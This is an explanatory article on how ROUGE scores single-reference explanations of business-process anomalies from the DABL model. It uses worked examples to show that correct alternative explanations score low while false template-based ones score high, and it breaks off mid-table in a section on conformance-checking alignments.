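# Scoring Answers When Several Are Right: ROUGE and the Explanation of Process Anomalies

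## What ROUGE measures and how it was used to score explanations of process anomalies

ROUGE is a set of measures for scoring computer-written text, called the candidate, against a text treated as the correct answer, called the reference. A program counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share and converts the count to a score between 0 and 1, which papers often print as a percentage. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California released ROUGE in 2004 to score automatic summaries, and researchers have since used it for other kinds of text.

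A correct answer can share few words with the reference, either because it words the same explanation differently or because it gives another that is equally true. This happens often with explanations of faults in a business process, because one fault can have several true descriptions. In *DABL* (2025), Guan, Cao and colleagues trained a language model of the same name to find such faults and explain each one in a sentence. They used ROUGE to score each explanation against a single reference, and warned that the scores might be too low because other explanations could also be correct.

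### Traces, process models and anomalies

A business process is a routine that an organisation runs repeatedly, such as filling an order or deciding on a loan. A trace is the ordered list of activities in one run of the process, and an event log is a recorded collection of traces. A process model is a formal description of which traces the process allows. In *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining*, Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which the model allows an order to be received, accepted and sent out for delivery, or received and rejected, and nothing else. The log may still contain a trace in which the package was sent out without the order having been accepted.

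Guan and colleagues use a loan application as an example. The bank checks the applicant's credit history, assesses the loan's risk and then assesses eligibility. If the applicant is not eligible, the bank rejects the application; otherwise it prepares an acceptance pack and sends it. The process model allows only these two traces. Suppose the event log contains a third, in which the bank sends the acceptance pack first, then does the three checks in the usual order, and prepares the pack last.

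In this trace, the bank sends the pack before it has checked anything or created the pack. A trace is a process anomaly if it breaks the order or the exclusions the process requires, as this one does. A trace in which the bank rejects the application and sends an acceptance pack would also be an anomaly, because rejection and acceptance exclude each other.

Software can find such traces by comparing each one with a process model, but Grohs, Rebmann and Rehse (2025) point out in *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* that many organisations have no model or only an outdated one. Statistical detectors need no model and flag rare traces, but some rare traces are proper and some common ones are not. Semantic anomaly detection, the approach behind DABL, relies on the meaning of the activity names. Rebmann and colleagues give the example of creating an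 invoice for a rejected purchase order, which is wrong however often it happens.

Earlier semantic detectors returned pairs of activities that occurred in the wrong order. For the loan trace, such a detector would ideally return four pairs, 'Send acceptance pack' with each of the four activities that follow it, and the user would have to work out that only one activity is out of place. DABL returns a sentence a clerk can act on, which describes 'Send acceptance pack' as "executed too early" and adds that "it should be executed after" 'Prepare acceptance pack'. A sentence is harder to grade than a pair because it can be right in more than one way, whereas a grader can look up a pair in the list of violations.

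### What ROUGE counts

Lin (2004) designed ROUGE to save human labour. He estimated that even simple manual grading of summaries at the scale of the 2003 Document Understanding Conference, a large summarisation contest sponsored by the US government, would take over 3,000 hours. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, where "understudy" refers to its role as a substitute for human graders.

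The basic unit is the n-gram, a run of *n* consecutive words. "Police killed the gunman" contains three 2-grams, or bigrams: "police killed", "killed the" and "the gunman". Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Lin defined ROUGE-N as a recall, which with one reference comes to:

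ROUGE-N = (n-grams that candidate and reference share) / (n-grams in the reference)

Recall suits summaries, where the main worry is that the system left something out, but a candidate can raise it simply by being long. Many users therefore add precision and combine the two as F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-2 is the version that counts bigrams. Guan and colleagues report its precision, recall and F1.

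ROUGE-L drops the requirement that matching words stand next to each other. It rests on the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed. For a reference *X* of *m* words and a candidate *Y* of *n* words, with LCS(*X*, *Y*) as the length of that sequence, Lin's formulas are:

recall = LCS(*X*, *Y*) / *m*

precision = LCS(*X*, *Y*) / *n*

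F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision)

The parameter β sets the weight of recall. At β = 1, the last line is F1. For the summarisation contest, Lin set β so high that only recall counted.

An example from Lin shows how ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L differ. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one of the reference's three bigrams, so ROUGE-2 is 1/3 for both. ROUGE-L is 3/4 for the first candidate, which keeps "police", "the" and "gunman" in order, and 2/4 for the second. Lin counts this in favour of ROUGE-L because it ranks the better sentence higher. However, the second candidate still gets half the maximum score even though it swaps the killer and the victim.

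To test whether ROUGE agrees with human opinion, Lin used the contest data from 2001 to 2003 and correlated each summarisation system's average ROUGE score with the average mark human judges gave it for content. For single-document summaries of about 100 words, scored against one reference, the correlation for ROUGE-2 was 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. For summaries of about ten words, which are closer in length to a DABL explanation, the correlation was 0.75 for ROUGE-2 and 0.97 for ROUGE-L. All of these figures concern the ranking of roughly a dozen systems by their averages. Lin did not test whether the score of a single answer separates a right answer from a wrong one.

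### How Guan and colleagues built DABL

To teach a language model this task, Guan and colleagues needed a log that covered many lines of business, with normal and anomalous traces and readable activity names. They found no such log, so they generated one.

They began with process models from three existing collections and kept those that had English labels and that software could convert into a form fit for simulation. They set aside 1,000 of the remaining 144,137 models for testing and used the other 143,137 for training. They then played out each training model, using a program to record the traces it allows with at most two rounds of any loop. This produced 1,574,381 normal traces.

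Guan and colleagues created the anomalies by altering normal traces. They used five ways of disturbing the order, each affecting up to three activities, and one way of combining mutually exclusive activities. They wrote one sentence template for each kind of anomaly and used the filled-in template as the reference.

| Kind | What the program did to a normal trace | Reference sentence (X, Y: activity names) |
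|---|---|---|
| Skip | left out a sequence of activities | The activities X are skipped before Y. |
| Insert | added random activities taken from any of the process models | The activities X should not be executed. |
| Rework | ran a sequence a second time, later in the trace | The activities X are reworked after Y. |
| Early | moved a sequence towards the start | The activities X are executed too early, they should be executed after Y. |
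| Late | moved a sequence towards the end | The activities X are executed too late, they should be executed before Y. |
| Exclusion | combined branches that exclude each other | The activities X are mutually exclusive with the activities Y, meaning they should not be executed within the same process instance. |

In the early template, Y is the activity directly before the moved sequence in the normal trace. In the late template, Y is the activity directly after it. The loan explanation includes 'Prepare acceptance pack' because of this rule.

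The exclusion anomalies took more work. Guan and colleagues converted each process model into a process tree, in which the leaves are activities and the inner nodes show whether the parts below them combine in sequence, as a choice, in parallel or in a loop. They then replaced one choice node with a parallel node and played out the altered tree. In the loan process, this produces traces in which the bank both rejects and accepts the application. The activities from the two branches of the original choice fill X and Y in the template.

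Altering a trace does not always make it anomalous. For example, swapping two activities that may come in either order leaves the trace valid. Guan and colleagues therefore discarded every altered trace that the original process model allows.

The training text for each trace was a short dialogue containing the trace, a question about whether it was normal or anomalous, the label, a question about the cause, and the reference sentence, in that order. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on these dialogues for two passes over the data. They used a single graphics card and QLoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights frozen in compressed form.

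In fine-tuning, DABL learned the diagnosis and the wording together, from the same six templates that supply the test references. ROUGE's penalty for paraphrase, the usual complaint about it, can therefore have lowered DABL's scores only slightly. When DABL is right but still loses points, the likely cause is that it gave a different true explanation of the fault. A general chatbot that explained the loan anomaly correctly in its own words would also lose points for its wording, so these references could not support a fair comparison between the two.

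### The scores and the caveat

Guan and colleagues ran two tests. The first covered the 1,000 process models they had set aside, with 13,694 anomalous traces from processes DABL had never met. For the second they drew 1,000 models from the training collection and simulated new anomalies on them, 19,627 in all. DABL had seen the normal traces of these processes but not the faults. They repeated each experiment five times and report the means, in per cent:

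| Test set | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen processes | 74.48 | 74.49 | 74.32 | 76.29 | 76.11 | 76.02 |
| Seen processes | 84.92 | 84.61 | 84.54 | 86.96 | 86.66 | 86.56 |

DABL reached an F1 of 91.88 on unseen processes and 96.87 on seen ones in the simpler task of classifying traces as anomalous or normal.

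Guan and colleagues call the explanation scores on unseen processes "relatively high" and conclude that DABL is effective at interpreting causes. They also take the small gap between precision and recall as a sign of good balance, but text length explains it more simply. Precision divides the number of matches by the length of the candidate, and recall divides the same number by the length of the reference. When both texts come from the same templates, their lengths are nearly equal, so precision and recall will be too, whether the explanations are good or bad.

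A ROUGE-2 F1 of 74 is an average over all the explanations, so it does not mean that 74 per cent of them were correct. The average could be the same if three quarters of the answers matched the reference word for word and the rest shared almost nothing with it, or if nearly every answer had one activity name wrong. Guan and colleagues do not report the spread of scores.

Guan and colleagues call DABL's ROUGE scores "relatively high", but their table has no other system to compare them with. The older detectors that DABL beat on detection return pairs of activities, which have no wording to score. Guan and colleagues also gave two anomalous traces to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GLM-3 and the original Llama 2, and printed the replies without scoring them. Some replies said that one cannot tell without more context, others said that the trace seemed normal, and Llama 2 only defined terms such as "trace".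 These models date from 2023, so their replies are a poor guide to what a current model would answer. The claim therefore rests on the absolute scores, and to judge those a reader needs to know what a wrong explanation would score. The paper does not report this. An explanation that names the right kind of anomaly but the wrong activities would still share all the fixed words of the template with its reference. Lin's evidence also supported using ROUGE to rank several systems, not to judge one system by its absolute score.

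Guan and colleagues also do not state how the anomalies that DABL missed entered the average. DABL's detection recall on the unseen processes was 89.79 per cent, so it missed about one anomaly in ten, and a trace it calls normal gets no explanation. According to the README of guanwei49's public *DABL* repository, the file for testing explanations "contains only anomalies", so normal traces played no part, but this does not show how the missed anomalies were scored. If each miss counted as zero, the explanations DABL did give would average roughly 83 in ROUGE-2 on the unseen processes (74.32 divided by 0.8979). If Guan and colleagues left the misses out, or asked for a cause regardless of the verdict, the average over explanations is the reported 74.32.

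The main caveat, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the figures may be underestimates, because a fault can have several interpretations and they kept only one reference for each fault. In their example, a process should run A, B, C, D, E, but the trace runs A, B, E, C, D. Either E came too early, or C and D came too late. Moving E after D or moving C and D before E restores the same normal trace, so there is no reason to prefer either explanation.

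The simulation makes the problem sharper than their example suggests. The program could have produced this trace as an early anomaly, by moving E towards the start, or as a late anomaly, by moving C and D towards the end. The reference records whichever move it happened to make. DABL gets only the finished trace, which is identical in both cases, and so has no way of telling which sentence is on file. (The printed example contains a slip, incidentally. In it C and D "should be executed after" B, which they already are in the faulty trace; the template for late activities would put them before E.)

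A second case comes from Guan and colleagues' test of DABL on a real log of university travel permits. In one trace, 'Start trip' comes before the permit request and all the approvals, and DABL's explanation is that 'Start trip' should not be executed. Guan and colleagues describe the same pattern in their text as a trip that started before the permit had gone through, which is an early anomaly, not an insertion. Most readers would agree with them, since the traveller did go on the trip and the log records its end. But deleting the premature start is one way to repair the order, and a single stored reference would arbitrarily favour one explanation over the other. The travel log has no references, so neither explanation received a score.

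How much the scores understate DABL's performance depends on how many anomalies have a second valid explanation and how often DABL chose it. Guan and colleagues count neither. Traces with more than one fault would also lower the scores. DABL explains one type of anomaly at a time, and the user has to correct the trace and resubmit it to get the next explanation. If a trace had two faults but only one reference explanation, DABL would score badly for correctly explaining the fault that the reference doesn't describe.

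### How later work scored its explanations

No system since DABL appears to explain process anomalies in free text and have a published score for its explanations. The most similar systems don't use free text. Busch et al. (2024), in *xSemAD*, which came out at about the same time as the DABL preprint, train a model to derive rules that a process should obey, for example that the credit check must precede approval or rejection. The explanation of an anomaly is then the rule it violates. Pyrih, Rebmann and van der Aa (2025), in *LLMs that Understand Processes*, train models on several process tasks, but in the anomaly tasks the models only classify a trace, or the order of two activities in it, as valid or invalid.

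Grohs and colleagues came closest to an independent check of DABL. They note that the original evaluation did not test whether DABL identifies the deviating activities, and they ran the published model again on new test traces. In scoring, they ignore the wording of the explanation and compare the type of deviation and the activities it names with the known fault, giving credit for a different but equivalent description.

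Evaluations of free-text explanations in two related tasks used no reference texts. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction* (2025), a language model describes a whole process, its bottlenecks and possible improvements, and a second language model scores the description from 1 to 10 on three criteria. Because these scores vary, the paper reports the mean over five explanations for each setting. *LogSemFuse* (2026) explains anomalies in software logs by listing the event patterns and rules behind an alarm together with a language model's reasoning. In a human study, participants preferred these explanations to ones that a language model had written directly.

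## Computing the scores by hand for two correct explanations and a wrong one

DABL's explanations are single sentences, so a reader can work out their ROUGE scores by hand. Guan and colleagues warn that a correct explanation may score too low. The same arithmetic shows that a false explanation can score higher than a correct one, a problem they do not mention.

A program first has to split the text into words. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, the manual page for the ROUGE function in the Python library TorchMetrics, gives a common set of rules for this. The function replaces every character that is not a letter or a digit with a space, splits the text at the spaces, and ignores capitalization. Stemming, which cuts off word endings so that "activity" and "activities" match, is off by default.

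### The example with activities A to E

The first case comes from Guan and colleagues. The process should run A, B, C, D, E, but the trace runs A, B, E, C, D. Suppose the stored reference describes E as the misplaced activity. After the clean-up it reads "the activity e is executed too early it should be executed after d", which has 13 words and so 12 word pairs.

In the other correct explanation, C and D are at fault. In Guan and colleagues' paper, it begins "the activities c and d are executed too late" and ends "they should be executed after b". It has 15 words and 14 pairs. Only four pairs occur in both sentences: "executed too", "should be", "be executed" and "executed after".

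ROUGE-2 recall = 4/12 = 0.33

ROUGE-2 precision = 4/14 = 0.29

ROUGE-2 F1 = 2 × 4 / (12 + 14) = 0.31

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences, which here is "the", "executed", "too", "should", "be", "executed", "after". It has seven words, so recall is 7/13, precision is 7/15 and F1 is 14/28, or 0.50.

Grammar accounts for part of the loss. The reference is about one activity and the alternative is about two, so "activity is" and "it" don't match "activities are" and "they". The mistake in the printed sentence slightly raises its scores. Correcting the ending to "before e" removes the match on "executed after", and the scores fall to 0.23 and 0.43.

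The explanation "the activity b is executed too early it should be executed after a" is false. B already comes straight after A in the trace, so a clerk who followed the explanation would change nothing. Nine of its 12 word pairs match the reference, all but "activity b", "b is" and "after a", and 11 of its 13 words match in order. It scores 0.75 in ROUGE-2 and 0.85 in ROUGE-L, against 0.31 and 0.50 for the correct alternative. Its ROUGE-2 score is also slightly above DABL's average F1 of 74.32 per cent on unseen processes.

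### An example with real activity names

One-letter names exaggerate the effect because they leave only two words for the diagnosis. A fairer test is a trace from a figure by Guan and colleagues, which records the process of equipping a new employee. Its activities are, in order, 'Add personal data', 'Procure work equipment', 'Select necessary work equipment' and 'Set up access rights hardware and software'. The company bought the equipment before choosing it. DABL's explanation, which can serve as the reference, is that 'Procure work equipment' came too early and belongs after 'Select necessary work equipment'. In the template's wording, this explanation has 18 words and 17 pairs of adjacent words.

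It is equally correct to say that 'Select necessary work equipment' came too late and belongs before 'Procure work equipment'. The two activities are adjacent, so both explanations imply the same swap.

The mirror statement also has 18 words and 17 pairs. Twelve pairs match:

- from the activity names, "select necessary", "necessary work", "procure work", and "work equipment" twice, since both sentences contain it twice
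- from the template, "the activity", "is executed", "executed too", "it should", "should be" and "be executed"
- from the join between name and template, "equipment is"

The five bigrams without a match are "activity select", "too late", "late it", "executed before" and "before procure", so ROUGE-2 is 12/17, or 0.71. The longest common subsequence has 13 words, so ROUGE-L is 13/18, or 0.72. Precision, recall and F1 are the same because the sentences are equally long.

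Three false explanations are useful for comparison. All three use the templates for early and late activities, and each happens to have 18 words.

| Candidate | Correct? | Matching pairs (of 17) | ROUGE-2 | Matching words in order (of 18) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'Select' is too late and belongs before 'Procure' | yes | 12 | 0.71 | 13 | 0.72 |
| 'Add personal data' is too early and belongs after 'Select' | no | 13 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.83 |
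| 'Procure' is too late and belongs before 'Select' | no | 13 | 0.76 | 16 | 0.89 |
| 'Select' is too early and belongs after 'Procure' | no | 15 | 0.88 | 15 | 0.83 |

The correct explanation comes last on both measures. Following the second row's advice would move the personal data later but still have the equipment bought before it is chosen. The last two rows recommend the order already in the trace. The third row contradicts the reference but differs from it in only two words, with "late" in place of "early" and "before" in place of "after".

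### How much of the score comes from the template

The early template contributes 11 fixed words to every sentence: "the activity", then the first name, then "is executed too early it should be executed after", then the second name. Nine word pairs lie wholly inside the fixed parts. Let the two names have *x* and *y* words. A false explanation that uses the right template but two wrong names, of the same lengths and with no words in common with the right ones, then scores:

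ROUGE-2 = 9 / (10 + *x* + *y*)

ROUGE-L = 11 / (11 + *x* + *y*)

With one-word names, these scores are 0.75 and 0.85, as in the false explanation about B. With the three-word and four-word names of the equipment example, they are 0.53 and 0.61. The longer the names, the less unearned credit a wrong answer gets.

The other templates have different amounts of fixed text. The next table gives the scores of an explanation that gets only the kind of anomaly right, assuming every name has three words and each slot holds one activity.

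| Kind of anomaly | Fixed words | Fixed pairs | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Rework | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Insert | 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Early or late | 11 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Exclusion | 19 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

An exclusion explanation that names two irrelevant activities therefore gets more than twice the ROUGE-2 score of an equally useless skip explanation. A test set with many exclusion anomalies would have a higher average score than one with many skips, even if the model were no better at diagnosis. Guan and colleagues report a single average for all kinds of anomaly.

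A correct explanation of an exclusion can also lose points because it names the activities in a different order. In another trace from Guan and colleagues, a shipper contacts both a container port and an airline, and DABL's explanation is that 'Contact airlines' and 'Contact container port' exclude each other. Swapping the two names doesn't change the meaning, but the swapped version scores 0.91 in ROUGE-2 and 0.88 in ROUGE-L. Replacing 'Contact container port' with 'Prepare delivery note' presumably makes the explanation false, since goods sent by air need a delivery note too. This version scores 0.83 in ROUGE-2 and 0.88 in ROUGE-L, the same ROUGE-L score as the correct one.

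A correct explanation can also score low if it follows a different template from the reference. DABL's explanation of the premature trip in the travel-permit log was that 'Start trip' should not happen at all. If the stored reference had been that 'Start trip' came too early and belonged after the director's final approval, DABL's sentence would have scored 0.33 in ROUGE-2 and 0.54 in ROUGE-L, even though it identifies the right activity. In the equipment example, a sentence with both activities wrong scores 0.53 and 0.61 as long as it uses the expected template.

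A correct explanation that doesn't follow the templates scores even lower. "The company bought the equipment before deciding what it needed" is correct, and a manager might prefer it to DABL's sentence. It shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 is 0. Three words match in order ("the", "equipment", "it"), which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.21. Paraphrasing also lowers scores in other subjects. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "It is freezing today" with the reference "The weather is cold today" and gets a ROUGE-2 of 0 and a ROUGE-L of about 0.44.

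False answers that copy the reference's phrases are also a familiar problem. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives an example about the purpose of the Apollo 11 mission. A false answer repeats the reference's phrases, including the astronauts' names, and so outscores a correct answer that uses "main goal" instead of the reference's "primary purpose". The problem is more extreme for the process explanations because references and answers share the same few templates.

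Scoring only the parts that vary might remove the template's contribution. Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, do something similar for models that imitate command-line output. Their system copies the recurring text from a stored template, and the model fills the gaps. They score the full output and the gaps separately, so the copied text cannot hide mistakes in the gaps.

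Removing the fixed words works for the example with one-letter names. The reference becomes "e d" and the false explanation becomes "b a", so the false explanation's ROUGE-L drops from 0.85 to 0. It fails in the equipment example, because the claim depends on "early" or "late" and "before" or "after", which were removed with the template. The explanation that contradicts the reference has the same two names in the same order, so it now scores 1. The correct mirror statement scores 4/7, or 0.57. The false statement that 'Select' came too early and belongs after 'Procure' gets the same score, because it has the same names in the same order as the mirror statement.

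### Why an average of 74 does not mean that 74 per cent are correct

If a correct explanation always scored 1 and a false one 0, the average would be the share of correct explanations. Neither holds here. Imagine a test set in which every trace resembles the equipment example. An average ROUGE-2 of about 0.74 could then come from any of these mixtures:

| Mixture of explanations | Share correct |
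|---|---|
| 45% identical to the reference, 55% with the right template and two wrong names (0.53 each) | 45% |
| 74% identical to the reference, 26% with no word pair in common with it and false | 74% |
| 13% identical to the reference, 87% correct mirror statements (0.71 each) | 100% |
| 91% with the direction reversed (0.76 each), 9% with two wrong names (0.53 each) | 0% |

The last mixture is implausible for a model that detects nine in ten anomalies and whose printed explanations mostly make sense. The first and third are more plausible. A model that often gets the kind of fault right but the activities wrong would produce something like the first, and a model that has learned how the process works but has no information about which activity the simulation moved would produce something like the third.

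As Guan and colleagues suspect, ROUGE underestimates correct explanations that differ from the reference. It also overestimates false explanations that follow the template, and the average score alone does not show which error is larger. DABL's higher scores on processes it saw in training are also hard to interpret, since they could come from better diagnoses, more exact copying of activity names, or a closer match with the simulation's choice between two correct accounts.

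Some researchers set a pass mark instead of averaging scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how to test software that detects false answers, follows earlier work and sets it at a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.3. On the figures above, this pass mark would be useless for process explanations, because the lowest-scoring template answer in the table of anomaly kinds gets 0.45. All of the template answers would pass, even with both activities wrong.

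The 0.3 threshold is also unfair to long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently fell below it, whether or not they were correct. The equipment example gives a similar limit. If a chatbot included the 18-word reference word for word in an answer of *n* words, its ROUGE-L F1 would be 36 / (18 + *n*), which drops below 0.3 once the answer has more than 102 words.

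### What changes with the software and its settings

All these scores depend on choices that papers often don't report. The table shows how some of these choices affect the scores of the two candidates from the example with activities A to E. Each cell gives ROUGE-2 first, then ROUGE-L.

| Setting | Correct: C and D are too late | False: B is too early |
|---|---|---|
| F1, no stemming, punctuation dropped | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
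| The same with stemming | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| The same without stemming, each punctuation mark a word | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.89 |
| Recall in place of F1 | 0.33 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Precision in place of F1 | 0.29 / 0.47 | 0.75 / 0.85 |

Stemming reduces "activity" and "activities" to the same stem, which adds one matching pair and one matching word to the correct explanation. It changes nothing in the equipment example, where all the activities are singular. If the program treats quotation marks, commas and full stops as words, both candidates gain, because all DABL's sentences have the same punctuation. No setting brings the correct explanation's score near the false one's, but stemming or punctuation alone moves it by 7 to 12 points on a scale of 100. A difference of that size between two papers may not reflect any difference between their models.

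One can also delete stopwords, common words such as "the" and "is". Lin ran his tests with the words as they stood, with stemming, and with stopwords removed. Removing stopwords doesn't solve the template problem, because it takes out the wrong words. With "the", "is", "too", "it", "should", "be", "after" and "before" deleted from the sentences of the equipment example, the correct mirror statement scores 0.60 in ROUGE-2 and 0.64 in ROUGE-L. The false statement about 'Add personal data' scores 0.60 and 0.73, and the one that contradicts the reference scores 0.80 and 0.91.

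Software packages differ on whether they remove stopwords. Google's *ROUGE score* is a Python package designed to reproduce the results of Lin's original Perl program. Its developers left out stopword removal, partly because the original list of about 600 words included numbers and the names of days and months, which matter in some tasks. They also warn that some other Python versions of ROUGE give different results from the original.

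The choice between recall and F1 barely matters when candidate and reference come from the same template, but it matters a good deal for free text. For example, an answer could give the equipment example's reference and then add the opposite, that 'Procure' came too late and belongs before 'Select'. This answer contradicts itself, yet its recall is 1 in both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L because it contains the whole reference. A short, true answer that says only that 'Procure work equipment' came too early has a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.47. F1 narrows the gap but still doesn't rank the better answer higher. The short answer scores 0.64 in ROUGE-2 and the self-contradictory one 0.65, and both score 0.67 in ROUGE-L.

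Google's package also offers two forms of ROUGE-L. One ignores line breaks and compares the texts as single sequences. The other treats each line as a sentence and, for each reference sentence, combines its matches across the candidate sentences. The two give the same score for one-sentence explanations but can differ for a chatbot's answer of several lines, so a paper that reports "ROUGE-L" for such answers should state which form it used.

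The rules for splitting text can also make a score meaningless. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and evaluation software, builds its ROUGE function on Google's package and lets the user supply a different tokeniser, the component that splits text into words. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that with the default tokeniser, the function can give zero or near-zero scores for text in non-Latin scripts. Process explanations could instead score too high. If a company put Chinese activity names into DABL's English templates and the program deleted the Chinese characters, only the template would remain, and every explanation of the right kind would score 1, whatever activities it named.

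Guan and colleagues kept only process models with English labels, so this problem does not affect their scores. But they do not name the ROUGE package they used or state whether it applied stemming. Such gaps are common. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), a review of more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE, found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and that many relied on packages with software errors. A later survey of 102 papers that evaluated text-generating systems, *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), found no details of the metric's implementation in 57.3 per cent of the papers from ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, and in 66.2 per cent of those from INLG, a smaller conference on text generation.

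## Finding out how many answers are valid

Even if Guan and colleagues had documented every setting, a reader could not tell how many correct explanations lost points. That depends on how many valid alternatives each trace has and how they differ from the reference, because better software can allow for some differences but not others.

### Differences in wording, detail and account

Two correct answers may differ only in wording, as DABL's sentence about the equipment and its plain-English version do. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) gives an example from fact-checking, where rewriting an explanation to make it more readable keeps its meaning but lowers its ROUGE score. Software that compares meanings could ignore this difference, since both versions make the same claim.

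Answers can also differ in how much detail they give. "'Procure work equipment' came too early" is correct, but it doesn't tell a clerk where the activity belongs. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had to decide how much detail to require when they collected explanations for pairs of sentences. Each pair's label showed whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. To explain an implication, a writer had to justify everything new in the second sentence, while one reason was enough for the other two labels. When Camburu and colleagues checked a sample, they gave an explanation with *k* of the *n* required reasons a partial mark of *k*/*n*. A text comparison can handle differences in detail once someone has set a rule like this.

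The hardest case is an answer that gives a different but equally correct account. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. In the reference reply, the operator asks when it happened, but the operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or promise to send someone.

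Gupta and colleagues asked people to rate 500 replies to 100 conversations and compared the ratings with automatic scores based on one reference. The rank correlation was 0.07 for ROUGE-L and at most 0.19 for five measures based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words or sentences. Current software compares meanings better, but that would not help here because asking when the break-in happened and asking whether anyone is hurt are different questions, so an accurate comparison should give the pair a low score.

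A careful reader can see that two explanations of a process anomaly, "'Procure' belongs after 'Select'" and "'Select' belongs before 'Procure'", require the same order. But "'Start trip' should not be executed" and "'Start trip' is executed too early" are different claims, and the reader needs the trace and the rules of the process to tell whether both are acceptable. The scorer therefore needs either several references or a way to check an explanation against the process.

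### Valid alternatives for each kind of anomaly

The table uses a process that should run A, B, C, D, E, except in the last row, which uses the loan application.

| Kind | Faulty trace | Reference | Valid alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | A, B, D, E | C is skipped before D | C is missing after B |
| Insert | A, B, X, C, D, E | X should not be executed | X is out of place between B and C |
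| Rework | A, B, C, D, B, C, E | B and C are reworked after D | The second B and the second C are surplus |
| Early | A, B, E, C, D | E is too early and belongs after D | C and D are too late and belong before E |
| Late | A, C, D, B, E | B is too late and belongs before C | C and D are too early and belong after B |
| Exclusion | The bank rejects the application, then prepares and sends the acceptance pack | The rejection excludes preparing and sending the pack | The same with the sides swapped; the rejection should not be there; the pack should not be there |

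When a process has choices, a skip can have several valid explanations that differ in more than wording. Suppose an insurer must phone or write to a customer between registering a claim and deciding it, and a trace contains neither step. The missing step could be the call or the letter, and the reference names whichever one was in the original trace. Or suppose a clerk may either request a guarantee and then check it, or do neither. If a trace has the request without the check, either the check is missing or the request should not be there. The first explanation uses the skip template and the second uses the insert template.

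Inserted activities leave the least room for disagreement because Guan and colleagues drew them from all of their process models. In one example, an activity called 'Experiment' appears in a loan application, and the only sensible advice is to remove it. In a real log, an extra activity is more likely to belong to the process, so it could also count as rework or a misplaced activity.

For rework, the number of surplus activities can depend on the process model. In a log of road traffic fines, DABL found a trace with four payments in a row. Its explanation was that 'Payment' and 'Payment' "are reworked after 'Payment'", which fits a process that expects two payments, but if the process expects one, three are surplus.

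Exclusions allow the widest variety of valid explanations. An explanation can name either of the two activities first, or treat either one as the mistake. Guan and colleagues also define exclusions as activities that should not occur together without an intermediate activity. In their example, a bank refuses an application and then accepts it although the customer has not reapplied. One could equally call this a skip, because the new application is missing.

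Early and late anomalies are regular enough that their valid descriptions can be counted. Take a process with five activities in a fixed order. Moving one block of neighbouring activities to another place can produce 20 different wrong orders. Each can be described in two ways, as one block coming too early or as the block it jumped over coming too late. Guan and colleagues' program moves at most three activities at a time. In 18 of the 20 cases, both blocks have three or fewer activities, so the program could have produced the trace by either move.

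With ten activities in a fixed order, the program can produce 155 wrong orders by a single move, and 63 of them could result from moving either of two neighboring blocks past the other. In the other 92, one of the two blocks has four or more activities. In the loan trace, likewise, 'Send acceptance pack' jumped over four activities, and calling those four too late would be true but clumsy. DABL never saw such a long list in its training references for late anomalies, so it would probably choose the same description as the reference. Mirrored descriptions should therefore lose the most points when the moves are short. Real process models also have choices and parallel branches, which change these counts.

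### Alignments and why several can be equally cheap

DABL's first test has 13,694 anomalous traces, too many for anyone to list the alternatives by hand. Conformance checking, the branch of process analysis that compares traces with process models, offers an automatic method. According to *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026), its state-of-the-art technique is the alignment, which matches a trace step by step with one of the sequences the model allows.

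An alignment has three kinds of steps, called moves. In a synchronous move, the trace and the model contain the same activity. In a log move, the trace contains an activity that the model doesn't have at that point. In a model move, the model requires an activity that the trace lacks. Usually, a synchronous move has a penalty of 0 and the other two have a penalty of 1 each. The program looks for an optimal alignment, which has the lowest total penalty.

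The equipment example has two valid answers. Suppose the process allows only the order 'Add personal data', 'Select', 'Procure', 'Set up access rights', but the trace has 'Procure' before 'Select'. A dash marks a gap.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alignment, trace | Add | Procure | Select | – | Set up |
| First alignment, model | Add | – | Select | Procure | Set up |
| Second alignment, trace | Add | – | Procure | Select | Set up |
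| Second alignment, model | Add | Select | Procure | – | Set up |

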